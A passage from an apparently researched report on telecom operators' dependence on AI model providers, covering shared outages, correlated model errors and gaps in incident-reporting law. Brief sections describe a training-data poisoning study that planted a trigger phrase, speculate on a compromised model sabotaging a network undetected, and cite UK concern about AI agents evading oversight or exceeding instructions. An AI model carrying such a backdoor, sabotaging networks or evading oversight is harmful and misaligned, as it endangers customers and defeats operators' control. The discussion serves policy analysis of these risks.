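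The outage also made the network harder to repair. Engineers normally reached equipment through a management network that depended on the core, so Rogers had to send people to the routers. Many staff could not call each other until the company sent them SIM cards from other operators. Engineers had no error logs at first and had made several changes that night, so they didn't know which one to undo. They took about 14 hours to find the cause.

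A hosted model would probably not have helped much, because the control centre had no backup connection through another operator. A model on Rogers' own servers would still have lacked the error logs, and GPT-5.5's accuracy on CTBench halved when it had only indirect evidence. If an agent had been making dozens of changes a night, the engineers would also have had many more changes to check.

Most of the remedies are ordinary engineering. Rogers limited the routing information its core routers accept, built a separate management network and bought backup connections from other companies. It also tests more changes in a laboratory and has improved its automatic rollback. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) accepts Xona's finding that these measures addressed the cause of the outage. Limiting what the core routers accept could have prevented the crash whether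 a person or an AI agent had deleted the filter. Rogers could set that limit itself, which supports the case for holding the operator responsible. A regulator that supervised only the model provider would have had no reason to check those routers.

### Outages attributed to a foundation model

A limited search of news coverage found no telecom outage attributed to a foundation model. This is some evidence that operators have kept the models away from the most dangerous settings or caught their mistakes, but it is fairly weak, because the public often doesn't learn exactly why a network failed. The causes of other recent outages are also in dispute. After Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and Apple all had failures within days of each other in November 2026, *Eight outages in six days* (Nandlall, 2026) considered explanations that included a coordinated attack and faster software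 changes.

A nationwide Verizon outage lasted ten hours, while the traditional industry target allows just over five minutes of downtime a year. The analyst Roger Entner estimated that about 1.5 million subscribers lost service and thought a small update to the 5G core had probably gone wrong, according to Fierce Network's *Verizon outage*. Verizon blamed a "software issue", which could mean an engineer's typing error, a vendor's bug or a bad configuration from a model. Fierce Network's *Is four nines the new five nines?* suggests that the precise cause may never have become known.

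## Whether reliance on a few model providers creates shared failures

An operator that loses its model can fall back on its engineers. If they can't keep the network running, its customers can often still place emergency calls over a rival's network. But they can't do this if the rivals lose their models at the same time and can't keep their networks running either.

The market is concentrated enough that several operators could lose access to a model at the same time. A few American companies supply most of the models that businesses pay for, and OpenAI alone supplies at least five large operators. But operators use hosted models mainly for customer service and office work, so a shared outage today would lengthen call-centre queues well before it interrupted phone service.

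### Model developers and clouds

In October 2026, 44.8% of the American businesses that use Ramp, an expense management company, paid Anthropic for AI and 40.6% paid OpenAI, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, came third with 6.3%. Each business counts once in these figures, whether it is a shop with one subscription or a phone company.

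Spending is a better guide to how much work the models do, but two prominent estimates come from investors. In *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 American decision-makers for the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures and estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on large language models in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Another venture capital firm, a16z, put OpenAI first with about 56%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic and a16z in OpenAI, so each firm's survey put its own investment in the lead. The a16z survey covered only 100 executives, all at very large companies, according to The Decoder. Still, the combined share of the three companies was similar in both surveys, at 88% in Menlo's estimate for 2025 and 89% in what a16z's executives expected for 2026.

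Competition authorities often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share and adding up the results. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated. On Menlo's figures, the three leading model providers alone score 2,770. The cloud market scores only about 1,360 on the shares in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026), which gives AWS 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%.

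Relying on a few model developers calls for different precautions than relying on a few cloud providers. An operator that buys Claude through both AWS and Google Cloud can keep using it if AWS goes down, but a flaw in Claude would affect it on both clouds. An operator that buys Claude and an OpenAI model through AWS can switch models if Claude has a flaw, but would lose access to both in an AWS outage.

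### What large operators have bought

| Operator | Outside model providers | Known uses |
|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Telekom | OpenAI, Google, ElevenLabs | Office work, live calls, radio capacity, fault repair |
| T-Mobile US | OpenAI | Customer service |
| SK Telecom | OpenAI, Anthropic, reportedly Perplexity | New services for customers |
| Orange | OpenAI, both hosted and open-weight | Includes plans to diagnose network problems |
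| AT&T | OpenAI, Anthropic, and open-weight models from Google and others | Employees' tools and telecom tasks |

The T-Mobile and SK Telecom entries come from IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI and Deutsche Telekom launch multi-year AI collaboration*. Deutsche Telekom, which owns most of T-Mobile US, serves more than 261 million mobile customers, according to OpenAI's *Bringing powerful AI to millions across Europe with Deutsche Telekom*. De Looper reports that Deutsche Telekom also gets early access to unfinished OpenAI models.

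All five operators buy from OpenAI, but they are large companies that announced their deals, so they may not be typical. Analysys Mason's *Telecoms operator AI/analytics activity tracker 1H 2026* covers more than 110 operators and their dealings with over 180 vendors. This suggests that the AI market as a whole is much more varied, though products from different vendors can contain the same model.

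Sharing a provider matters less if the model does unimportant work. *AI nelle reti Tlc ferma al 16%*, an Italian news report by Federica Meta (2026), reports that 16% of operators' AI is used in the network, with much of the rest in customer service and business functions. Shared reliance on the same providers is harder to see in the network itself. Deutsche Telekom built its network agents with Google's Gemini, while AT&T prefers models it can adapt and run itself.

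### One provider's outage

Outages are the best-documented kind of shared failure. These are five large ones from 2025, with the causes that the companies gave.

| Date | Service | Approximate length | Cause | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 June | OpenAI | More than 10 hours | An operating system update cut servers off from the network | ChatGPT and business customers, partially |
| 12 June | Google Cloud | More than 7 hours | A policy change with blank fields crashed the software that checks requests | Worldwide, including hosted models |
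| 20 October | AWS, Northern Virginia | 15 hours | A fault in the automatic system that manages a database's network addresses | Thousands of companies, including the AI search service Perplexity |
| 29 October | Microsoft Azure | More than 8 hours | A faulty configuration change | Worldwide, including Microsoft's own services |
| 18 November | Cloudflare | Almost 6 hours | A database change doubled the size of a file that its servers load | Many websites, including those of ChatGPT and Claude |

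Four of the five began with a change the company itself made, like the deleted filter at Rogers. Google's bad change reached its regions around the world within seconds, so a backup in another Google region would not have helped at first.

The Cloudflare outage suggests that using two model providers is not always sufficient protection, because both can depend on the same supplier. Cloudflare carries and filters web traffic for other companies, including the competitors OpenAI and Anthropic. When it failed, many people lost access to ChatGPT and Claude at once, although neither company's models had broken. An operator's software usually reaches a model by a different route from the public website, so it might have kept working, but the operator would need to check this for each provider.

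Reliability seems to have got worse in 2026, judging by Ookla's counts of disrupted days. In the spring, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* listed frequent Claude outages among the reasons Anthropic might lose its lead. Cloud sites can also fail together for physical reasons, such as the Iranian drone strikes on AWS in March.

None of these outages appears to have stopped a phone network by cutting off its access to a model. All five in the table lasted less than a day, and a control centre with enough practised engineers could work without a model for that long.

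### One flawed update or compromised model

The usual precedent for a flawed model update is the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Copenhagen Economics' *The Telecom Sector's Contribution to Europe's Security and Resilience* (2025), which a European operators' association commissioned, cites an estimate that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies more than $5 billion. CrowdStrike's software updated itself on customers' own machines, but open-weight models don't update themselves, so a bad new version would spread only as fast as operators chose to install it.

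Hosted models have had milder problems of this kind. For several weeks in August and September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 on Anthropic's own service, but the share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and was far smaller on Google's cloud. So the quality of a model can depend on which company runs it. An operator that called Anthropic directly would have found the service online and responding, but with more bad answers than usual.

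The danger from a compromised model is harder to estimate. In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a certain phrase. The number needed was about the same for models with 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Developers train on much of the same public text, so one attacker's documents could end up in the training data of several competing models. However, gibberish is easy to notice, and making a model sabotage a network undetected would probably be much harder.

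### Different models with the same mistakes

Separate providers could still fail together if their models tended to be wrong about the same things. Much of the research on this builds on *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021), which shows mathematically that a group can make worse decisions overall when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is the most accurate one for each member alone. Its examples are decisions such as hiring, where employers compete for the same applicants. Network operators don't compete to repair each other's faults, so the theorem has little bearing on control centres. A second model is still a poor check on the first, however, if both make the same mistakes.

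*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face (349 models and 12,032 questions) and Helm (71 models and 14,042 questions). When two models both got a question wrong on Helm, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, averaged across pairs of models, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

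Buying models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared failures. Among models on Hugging Face, sharing a developer raised a pair's agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. An operator that buys two of the most accurate models may therefore get two that make similar mistakes.

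In a simulation of hiring, Kim and colleagues had up to 20 employers each use a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview, but around 20% got none when the employers used the models. The 20% figure overstates the problem, because models should agree in rejecting unsuitable applicants, but it suggests that adding models may bring much less variety than expected.

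The comparison with random guessing is probably also too harsh. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of too much agreement depends on how much agreement one expects. Two models that both pass easy questions and fail hard ones will agree more than their overall accuracy predicts, even if nothing else connects them. Agreement also rises because models, like people, choose some wrong answers more often than others. These patterns help explain the agreement, but an operator whose two models both miss a fault has the same problem whatever the reason.

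Suppose a model misdiagnoses 10% of faults, and a second model with the same accuracy diagnoses each fault separately as a check. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of faults. If the second model also misdiagnoses half the faults that the first gets wrong, both are wrong on 5%. At Helm's 60% agreement rate when both models are wrong, they would give the same wrong diagnosis for 3% of all faults, and the operator would get no warning because the diagnoses match.

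Evidence from telecom is limited and mixed. In CTBench, all four agents struggled to find shut-down interfaces, even though their models came from four developers. But Claude Sonnet 5.5 was much better than GPT-5.5 at inferring faults from indirect clues. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models give conflicting predictions. An operator adding a second model could therefore choose the candidate that does best on the faults its first model gets wrong.

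### Three operators with a 1% risk each

Suppose three operators each have a 1% chance of losing their model in a given month. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three lose their models in the same month is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If the operators share a provider whose failures are the only risk, all three lose their models together in one month out of a hundred on average, or about once every eight years.

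Most real cases fall between fully independent and fully shared failures. Operators with different providers may still depend on the same cloud, traffic filter or government. Reliability engineers often split each operator's risk into a common part that affects all operators at once and a separate part that affects only that operator. If three operators each have a 1% chance of failure in a given month, and a tenth of that risk is common, all three will fail together about one month in a thousand.

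| Common part of each operator's risk | Chance that all three fail in a month | Roughly once every |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 | 83,000 years |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 800 years |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 83 years |
| 50% | 1 in 200 | 17 years |
| All | 1 in 100 | 8 years |

If just 1% of the risk is shared by all three operators, a triple failure is about 100 times as likely as it would be if their failures were independent. A regulator should therefore not assume that the chance is close to one in a million just because the three operators use different providers.

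Sharing a model provider makes operators' failures coincide, without making any individual operator less reliable. If three operators each lose their model one month in a hundred, at least one is affected in about 3% of months when their failures are independent, but in only 1% when they share a provider and fail together. Three independent six-hour outages in the same 30-day month would all overlap only about once in 5,000 times, while outages with a common cause usually start together.

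These are the chances of losing a model, and a network can normally run without one. The chance of three networks failing also depends on how likely each operator's fallback is to fail. Those failures could be related too, for instance if all three operators rely on the same integrator for emergency staff.

### What it takes to switch

Hosted models are easier to replace than most things in a network, and many businesses already pay for more than one. Kharazian reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses paid both OpenAI and Anthropic early in 2026, twice as many as a year before. The October figures imply that this share has risen to at least 28.6%, because the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, but only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI.

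Subscribing to two models does not necessarily give a company a backup. Kharazian notes that engineers may prefer one model while the sales team uses another. If the engineers' model fails, they would need to test the sales team's model before moving their work to it.

AT&T has gone further, with a router that sends each request to the cheapest model that can handle it. The router can even change models mid-conversation, according to GSMA Intelligence's *AT&T charts a new course with OTel 2.0*. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* reports that quality fell by only 2% when AT&T moved work to cheaper models. This is good evidence that a large operator can spread ordinary work across several models, but weaker evidence for fault repair, because the figure concerns work by AT&T's employees, and a 2% average loss could hide a much larger one on rare, difficult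 faults. The router also adds a new point of failure that can stop every request, so it needs its own backup.

The main costs of switching come before and after the engineer changes the connection:

- Retesting. To be 95% confident that a new model makes a serious error in fewer than 1% of cases, an operator needs about 300 test cases without one. If an expert spent 50 minutes checking each answer, that would take 250 hours, or about six weeks for one engineer. Past faults with known answers would make it much quicker.
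- Prompts. Engineers write instructions around one model's habits, and an agent also needs the model to call its software tools in the right format. A new model may misread an instruction that the old one followed reliably.
- Fine-tuning. An operator usually can't move a hosted model's extra training to another provider. It can keep the training data, but has to repeat the training and then the tests.

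An operator can do most of the work of an emergency switch in advance by keeping a second model tested and ready. But it then has to repeat the tests whenever either model changes, which may cost more over several years than switching once in an emergency.

Competitors may also lack the capacity to take on all of a failed provider's customers at once. On Menlo's spending figures, if OpenAI failed and all its business moved to competitors, their business would grow by about 37%. If Anthropic failed, the increase would be about 67%. Spending is only a rough measure of computing load, but an operator that plans to switch in an emergency should probably reserve capacity. It would also help if regulators tested several operators' plans together, because a plan that works for one operator could fail when all of them switch.

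### Open-weight models and Open Telco AI

An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't lose service when the developer has an outage. AT&T increased the share of its AI use served by open models from 20% in May 2026 to 40% by September, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Their Hyperscaler Partners*. Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T's AI 'tokenomics' strategy* reports that the company aims to reach 65% to 70%. But Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* estimates that at most 6.4% of American businesses that spend on AI use open models.

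The industry is trying to make telecom-specific models easier to adopt. In March 2026, GSMA, the mobile operators' association, launched Open Telco AI, a programme that offers shared models, data, tests, tools and computing power for telecom. AT&T was a founding supporter. Writing for AT&T, Markus (2026) argues in *Creating and Sharing Dedicated AI Models for the Telco Industry* that leading general-purpose models weren't built for telecom and that the industry would benefit from its own.

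OTel 2.0, AT&T's telecom model, was trained partly on the programme's data. GSMA supplied about 15 billion tokens of material from standards bodies, and another 10 billion came from a telecom collection that GSMA released with the AI company Pleias. AT&T and its partners added the rest of the 400 billion tokens. The model scored 91.74% on the programme's leaderboard, where the top three models are all adapted for telecom.

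The programme's common set of tests makes it cheaper for an operator to compare models and keep a second one ready. But if many operators adopt OTel 2.0, they will share any flaws it has, including any inherited from Google's Gemma 4. Other models trained on the same GSMA data may repeat the same errors. AT&T also used Microsoft's Phi-4 to prepare data and generate some of it, so Phi-4's mistakes could have entered the training material.

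An open-weight model can depend on a cloud company too. AT&T processed about a trillion tokens on Microsoft's Azure cloud while developing OTel 2.0. An operator that runs the finished model on Azure would lose access to it during an outage, unless it kept a copy somewhere else. Keeping a copy is much easier with an open-weight model than with a hosted one.

The programme is still at an early stage. In November 2026, GSMA and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, signed a letter of intent to work on it together, but the letter is not binding and has no funding or timeline yet, according to *GSMA and ITU sign letter of intent on telecom AI* (de Looper, 2026).

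### When a provider or government withdraws access

Withdrawal of access differs from an outage because nobody is trying to restore the service. It can last indefinitely and result from a decision that has nothing to do with the operator.

Providers sometimes withdraw access on their own initiative. In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies that are majority-owned by businesses from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those companies operate. A European telecom operator could therefore lose access to Claude if Chinese companies bought a majority stake in it. Sanctions can have a similar effect. In July 2025, the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which Russia's Rosneft owns a large stake, and Microsoft cut off Nayara's service. Microsoft restored it within days, after Nayara went to court.

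A government order can affect more companies at once. The White House order of June 2026 covered only two new models from one developer, and a European operator could have moved to an older Claude model or to OpenAI. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are all American, and so are the three largest cloud companies. A broader order could stop a European operator from using its main model and its backup on the same day, even if they came from different developers and ran on different clouds. The chance of such an order is probably low, since it would badly damage American companies' business abroad, but almost every European operator shares the risk.

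Running an American open-weight model in Europe would protect against most of this, because the US government can't delete copies that operators already have. It could still stop the developer from publishing new versions. European models would avoid that risk, and *Monday (telco diary)* (Blackman, 2026) describes the launch of one, Soofi S, as part of a wider push for independence. Deutsche Telekom has also built an AI cloud in Germany with NVIDIA. That keeps data and machines in the country, but the company would still depend on an American supplier for new chips.

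## Whether incident reporting rules would reveal model failures

A regulator could trace outages at several operators to one bad model update only if the operators' reports mentioned the model. Under current rules, regulators in Europe and the United States should hear about almost any large outage within a few days. But they may well not learn that a foundation model caused it, and they will rarely hear about a model's mistake that an engineer caught in time.

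### Who has to report

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Deadlines | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2, Article 23 | Operators, cloud companies and managed service providers, to a national authority or response team | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72 hours, final report a month after the notification | Applies through national laws |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems, to a national authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, from December 2027 |
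| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice allows 2 to 15 days | Applies now |
| UK Communications Act | Operators, to Ofcom | As soon as reasonably practicable; Ofcom's guidance asks for urgent reports in 3 hours and most others in 72 | Applies now; Ofcom is revising the thresholds |
| UK cyber bill | Essential, digital and managed services, to their regulator | First notice in 24 hours, full report in 72 hours | Not yet law; mostly excludes phone networks |
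| US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Larger critical infrastructure organisations, to CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | Needs a final rule from CISA |
| US telecom outage rules | Operators, to the FCC | Notice in 2 hours, first report in 3 days, final report in 30 days | Applies now |

Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption to the service, financial loss for the company or considerable damage to other people. In the early warning, the company has to state little more than whether it suspects an attack and whether other countries could be affected. The 72-hour notification adds a first assessment of the damage. The company doesn't have to give the likely root cause until the final report.

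The European Commission has proposed changes to how companies report incidents, but they would do little to reveal model failures. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a single online entry point for reports under NIS2 and several other EU laws, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. In January 2026, it also proposed amendments to NIS2 that are meant to simplify compliance, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*.

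The AI Act's reporting trigger is narrower. A "serious incident" must involve a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. The voluntary code of practice for the most powerful models builds on the same list. Under the code, providers should file a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in such a disruption of critical infrastructure. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

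In Britain, operators report any "security compromise" that significantly affects their network, whether or not an attack caused it. Ofcom's guidance sets numerical thresholds for reporting, and in May 2026 the regulator proposed new ones. Mobile operators currently use their own definitions of a major failure, which has made their reports inconsistent, according to the law firm CMS's *Ofcom consults on updated telecoms security incident reporting guidance* (2026). Ofcom wants common thresholds based on how many customers and mobile sites are affected and how long the failure lasts. Even a single rural site failing for eight hours would meet the thresholds. Ofcom planned to publish its final decision in the autumn of 2026.

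### A bad update and a three-hour outage

Suppose the invented control centre uses version B, in which an AI agent applies its own changes. On Monday night, the provider of its hosted model changes the software that runs the model but keeps the same version name. The model starts misreading certain alarms. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the agent applies a faulty change to the core, and 300,000 mobile customers lose service. Engineers restore the old settings at noon.

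#### In the EU

The operator almost certainly has to report the outage under NIS2, although the thresholds for telecom companies differ between countries. If it notices the outage immediately, it must send an early warning by 9 a.m. on Wednesday and a fuller notification by 9 a.m. on Friday. The final report is due about a month later.

In that report, the operator could truthfully give "configuration error" as the root cause, and Article 23 doesn't require it to say who or what wrote the configuration. A careful operator would probably mention the model if it knew the model had contributed. But because the model's version name hadn't changed, the operator's engineers might spend weeks looking for a fault in their own software. Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025 lasted for weeks, and an individual customer would have found it hard to tell them from chance errors.

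The model provider probably has no duty to report, even if it counts as a cloud company. Under the Commission's 2024 regulation, a cloud company has a significant incident if, for example, its service is completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. Limited availability counts if it lasts over an hour and affects more than 5% of the service's EU users or more than a million of them, whichever is smaller. In this case the model answered every request. A lawyer could argue that the update compromised the integrity of the data the service processed, but that criterion has a similar user threshold, and a bug that affects only network alarms might affect a tiny share of the provider's customers.

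NIS2 also requires companies to notify their customers, where appropriate, of a significant incident that is likely to harm the service. The provider doesn't have this duty if the bug isn't a significant incident for the provider itself. It could find the bug on Wednesday and fix it without telling the operator, who would then finish its own report without knowing about the bug.

The AI Act would add little here. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the control centre's agent is probably not high-risk. Even if it were, a disruption that ends after three hours is not irreversible in any ordinary sense. If the agent were high-risk and someone died because an emergency call failed, the operator, as the system's provider, would probably have to report the death. But Article 73(9) largely exempts providers of listed high-risk systems from this duty if another EU law already imposes equivalent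 reporting. The exemption is meant to prevent duplicate reports, but if NIS2 counts as equivalent, it would remove the report with the most information about the model. The operator would send only the NIS2 report, which doesn't have to mention AI.

The provider has a reporting duty under Article 55 only if its model is in the systemic-risk category, and the word "irreversible" again limits which incidents it must report. The provider also has to know that its model was involved. Under the code of practice, providers should look for incidents in sources such as news reports and make it easy for customers to report problems. Neither measure will help much if news reports attribute the incident to a configuration error.

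#### In the UK

Ofcom measures the largest outages in user-hours, the number of customers affected multiplied by the hours they went without service. An outage affecting 300,000 customers for three hours comes to 900,000 user-hours. That is below the current threshold of 3 million for the most urgent category, which the outage would reach after ten hours, and below Ofcom's proposed threshold of 1.5 million, which it would reach after five. The operator would still have to report the outage, probably within 72 hours, or sooner if other factors such as lost emergency calls made it urgent.

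Ofcom's proposed forms come closer than NIS2 to collecting the information needed to identify a model failure. They would add a field for third-party details to the reports that operators submit in bulk, and explain more clearly what a completed form should contain. CMS notes that Ofcom also plans to clarify how operators should report failures involving a third party, and that an operator remains responsible for collecting the facts even if another company runs the network it relies on. An operator could name its model provider in the new field, but it might assume that "third party" means only the company that owns the masts.

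The provider has no duty to report to Ofcom. Under the 2022 security regulations, the operator's contract should require the provider to help resolve the incident, but the operator has to suspect the provider before it can ask for help.

The UK's cyber bill wouldn't apply to the outage in the phone network. If the same agent also broke the operator's data centre, the operator would have to report that part within 24 hours and again within 72, once the new rules were in force. It is still hard to predict which incidents would qualify, because ministers will define a "significant impact" in later regulations, according to the law firm RPC's *Cyber_Bytes*. Howse (2026) found in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill as govt weighs extra AI controls* that the government also widened the data companies must consider when deciding whether to report, in a change made in September.

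#### In the United States

The FCC's threshold is much lower than Ofcom's. An operator generally has to report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and could affect at least 900,000 user-minutes. This outage comes to 54 million user-minutes, or 60 times the threshold. The operator would have to notify the FCC within two hours of discovering the outage, before service was restored. In later reports, it would choose a cause from a set list that includes software faults and procedural errors by the operator or a vendor. A bad model update could fit several of these categories, so two operators with the same problem might report different causes.

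CIRCIA would probably not cover the outage, because the law defines a cyber incident as something that jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority". The operator gave the agent permission to change the core, and the provider was entitled to update its own software. If an attacker had tampered with the model, the operator would have 72 hours to report it to CISA, once a final rule was in effect.

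A law California passed in 2025 requires large AI developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The definition covers things such as deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so an outage that harmed nobody would not qualify.

| Regime | Must the operator report? | Must the model provider report? | Would the report have to identify the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 | Yes | Probably not | No |
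| AI Act, high-risk systems | Probably not | No, if it only supplies the model | Yes, if a report were due |
| AI Act, systemic-risk models | No | Probably not | Yes, if a report were due |
| Ofcom | Yes | No | Not expressly |
| UK cyber bill | Not for the phone network | Probably not | No |
| CIRCIA | Probably not | Probably not | No report due |
| FCC | Yes | No | Not expressly |

#### If several operators have the same outage

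The gap matters more when several operators use the same model. Suppose the update causes a similar outage at three operators in three EU countries. Each operator reports a configuration error to its own authority. None reports the incident as cross-border, because none knows about the other outages.

Under NIS2, each country sends ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, an anonymised and aggregated summary every three months of the incidents that companies have reported. For outages in early March, the final reports would arrive in early April. ENISA might not receive the summary until summer, and it would show the outages only as three more configuration errors.

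The provider could find the pattern much faster from its customers' complaints. Requiring it to warn business customers when it finds that an update has made a model worse at something they rely on would therefore help more than a shorter deadline for operators. The provider wouldn't need to name the other customers. The requirement would need a reasonable threshold, because almost every update makes a model slightly worse at something.

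### When an engineer catches the mistake

Now suppose the control centre uses version A. The model drafts the same faulty change, but an engineer notices the problem and rejects the change, so nobody loses service.

The operator doesn't have to report this near miss under any of the rules in the first table. NIS2 defines a near miss as an event that could have compromised data or services but didn't, and lets companies report one voluntarily. Under the EU's code of practice, a provider that reports a serious incident should include data on related near misses, but near misses alone don't require a report. British telecom law may require an operator to tell Ofcom about an attacker who has got into a position to cause a serious failure, even if the attacker has done nothing yet, but it imposes no similar duty when the operator's own model proposes to cut off 300,000 people.

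That loses useful information. The near miss and the outage have the same cause, so the regulator could have warned version B's operator if version A's operator had reported first.

However, a duty to report every rejected draft would be useless. The control centre in the earlier example has 12 serious faults a day. If its model misdiagnosed 10% of them and its engineers caught every mistake, they would reject about 438 drafts a year. Five such operators would send the regulator nearly 2,200 reports a year, most of them about ordinary errors that the engineers were there to catch. If the models were only as accurate as GPT-5.5 is on CTBench, the total would be more than 11,000.

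A narrower rule would be more practical. Operators could report a near miss if the change would have caused an outage large enough to report, or if the share of rejected drafts rose sharply after an update. If that share went from 10% to 25% in a week, the regulator would want to know even if no single draft was alarming. Operators would have to count rejected drafts, which they should do anyway to know whether they can trust the model.

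Engineers may also hesitate to report mistakes that could embarrass their employer or lead to a fine. American aviation dealt with a similar problem in the 1970s by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect confidential reports from pilots and controllers. A telecom scheme could likewise send reports of near misses to a technical body such as ENISA or the UK's AI Security Institute and not use them for enforcement.

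### The British amendment on AI incidents

The British government first rejected asking about AI in incident reports, then partly changed its mind. In February 2026, a committee of MPs debated Iqbal Mohamed's amendments to the cyber bill. According to the debate on TheyWorkForYou, the amendments would have made organisations covered by the bill describe any machine learning system associated with an incident and the system's role in it. Organisations would also have had to say whether the system had failed in a way that was new to their sector, even if someone had prevented the harm. The national cyber response team would then have had 72 hours to pass technical details to the AI Security Institute.

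The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill didn't specify any risk factors for reporting, and that singling out AI would give "undue priority" to one source of risk. This isn't very convincing, because including a question about one risk on a form doesn't rank it above others. NIS2 already requires early warnings to state whether an attack is suspected, and nobody takes this to mean that other causes, such as floods, matter less. The MPs withdrew the amendments without a vote.

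By October, the government was more worried. In a written statement on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) said the government was considering how the bill could better address AI-related cyber risks and loss of control, including how organisations could identify and report near misses. Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes loss of control as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. The government also began planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm, because it thinks such an incident could spread faster and further than the ones it is used to.

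The written statement refers to agents that increasingly act on their own and may go beyond their instructions, but it doesn't name an event that prompted the change. Collins (2026), in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister*, also reports that Narayan wanted more done about unauthorised activity by AI agents. The bad update in the invented control centre is a different problem, since the agent does what the operator allowed but does it badly.

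The government tabled its amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper reports that its stated purpose is to help the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Later regulations will set out the details, after a consultation with industry. According to Smith, ministers could inspect AI companies, test their platforms and require developers to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refuse.

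If that reading is right, the amendment could fill the largest gap in the worked example. The operator can report that its network failed, but only the provider can explain what changed on Monday night. An authority with the power to question the provider could get that explanation and ask which other customers received the same update.

#### Reach and scrutiny

Smith objects that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and depends on access to American and Chinese models. She cites a Centre for the Governance of AI finding that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. If developers found the new powers burdensome, British companies might have to wait longer for the best models.

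The concern is reasonable, but those figures predate the amendment, and delays can have many causes. The effect would also depend on how ministers used the power. A company might decide not to sell in Britain if ministers demanded tests of every new model before release, but a request for records after a serious outage would hardly deter it. The clause would be easier to defend if ministers could use the strongest powers only after an incident or near miss.

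Smith's second objection, about scrutiny, is harder to answer. MPs had finished their main debates on the bill by 16 June, and peers had held committee debates on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. A broad new power introduced in late October got much less attention than the rest of the bill. The later consultation will help, but Parliament usually can't amend the resulting regulations.

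The amendment was probably in the package that the Commons considered on 24 November, before the bill's return to the Lords. Martin reports that the two Houses also have to resolve an October vote in which peers defeated the government and called for regular reviews of whether the legislation works. Such a review could examine whether AI incidents go unreported.

#### Whether it would help phone networks

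The amendment may do little for telecom, because it belongs to a bill that mostly leaves out phone networks. Smith thinks that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, the model's developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier, even if the model were open-weight. The open-weight case is doubtful, since the critical-supplier test would rarely cover such a developer. Ministers could presumably investigate an incident at a data centre and learn something that also helped phone companies, but it is much less clear that they could investigate a failure in a mobile core.

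More simply, Ofcom could add questions to the reporting forms it is already revising, asking whether an automated system proposed or made the change that caused an outage, which model it used and who supplied it. That would cover the phone networks that the bill leaves out. Ofcom still couldn't make the provider explain an update to the model, but it could see when several operators had named the same model.

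### Proposals to put AI incidents into telecom law

*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) proposes a broader version of this for India. It argues that telecom AI incidents should be a separate category from cyberattacks and data breaches. Because India has no general AI law, the paper examines which of these incidents the country's cybersecurity, telecom and data protection rules would cover.

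The cybersecurity rules rely on ideas such as "unauthorized access", "denial of service" and breaches of a security policy. An AI system can do considerable harm without any of these. The paper's example is a biased model that gives one group of customers consistently worse service. The network never goes down, so the operator has nothing to report. Similarly, if a model slowly became worse at diagnosing faults, customers would have longer outages, but no single event would stand out.

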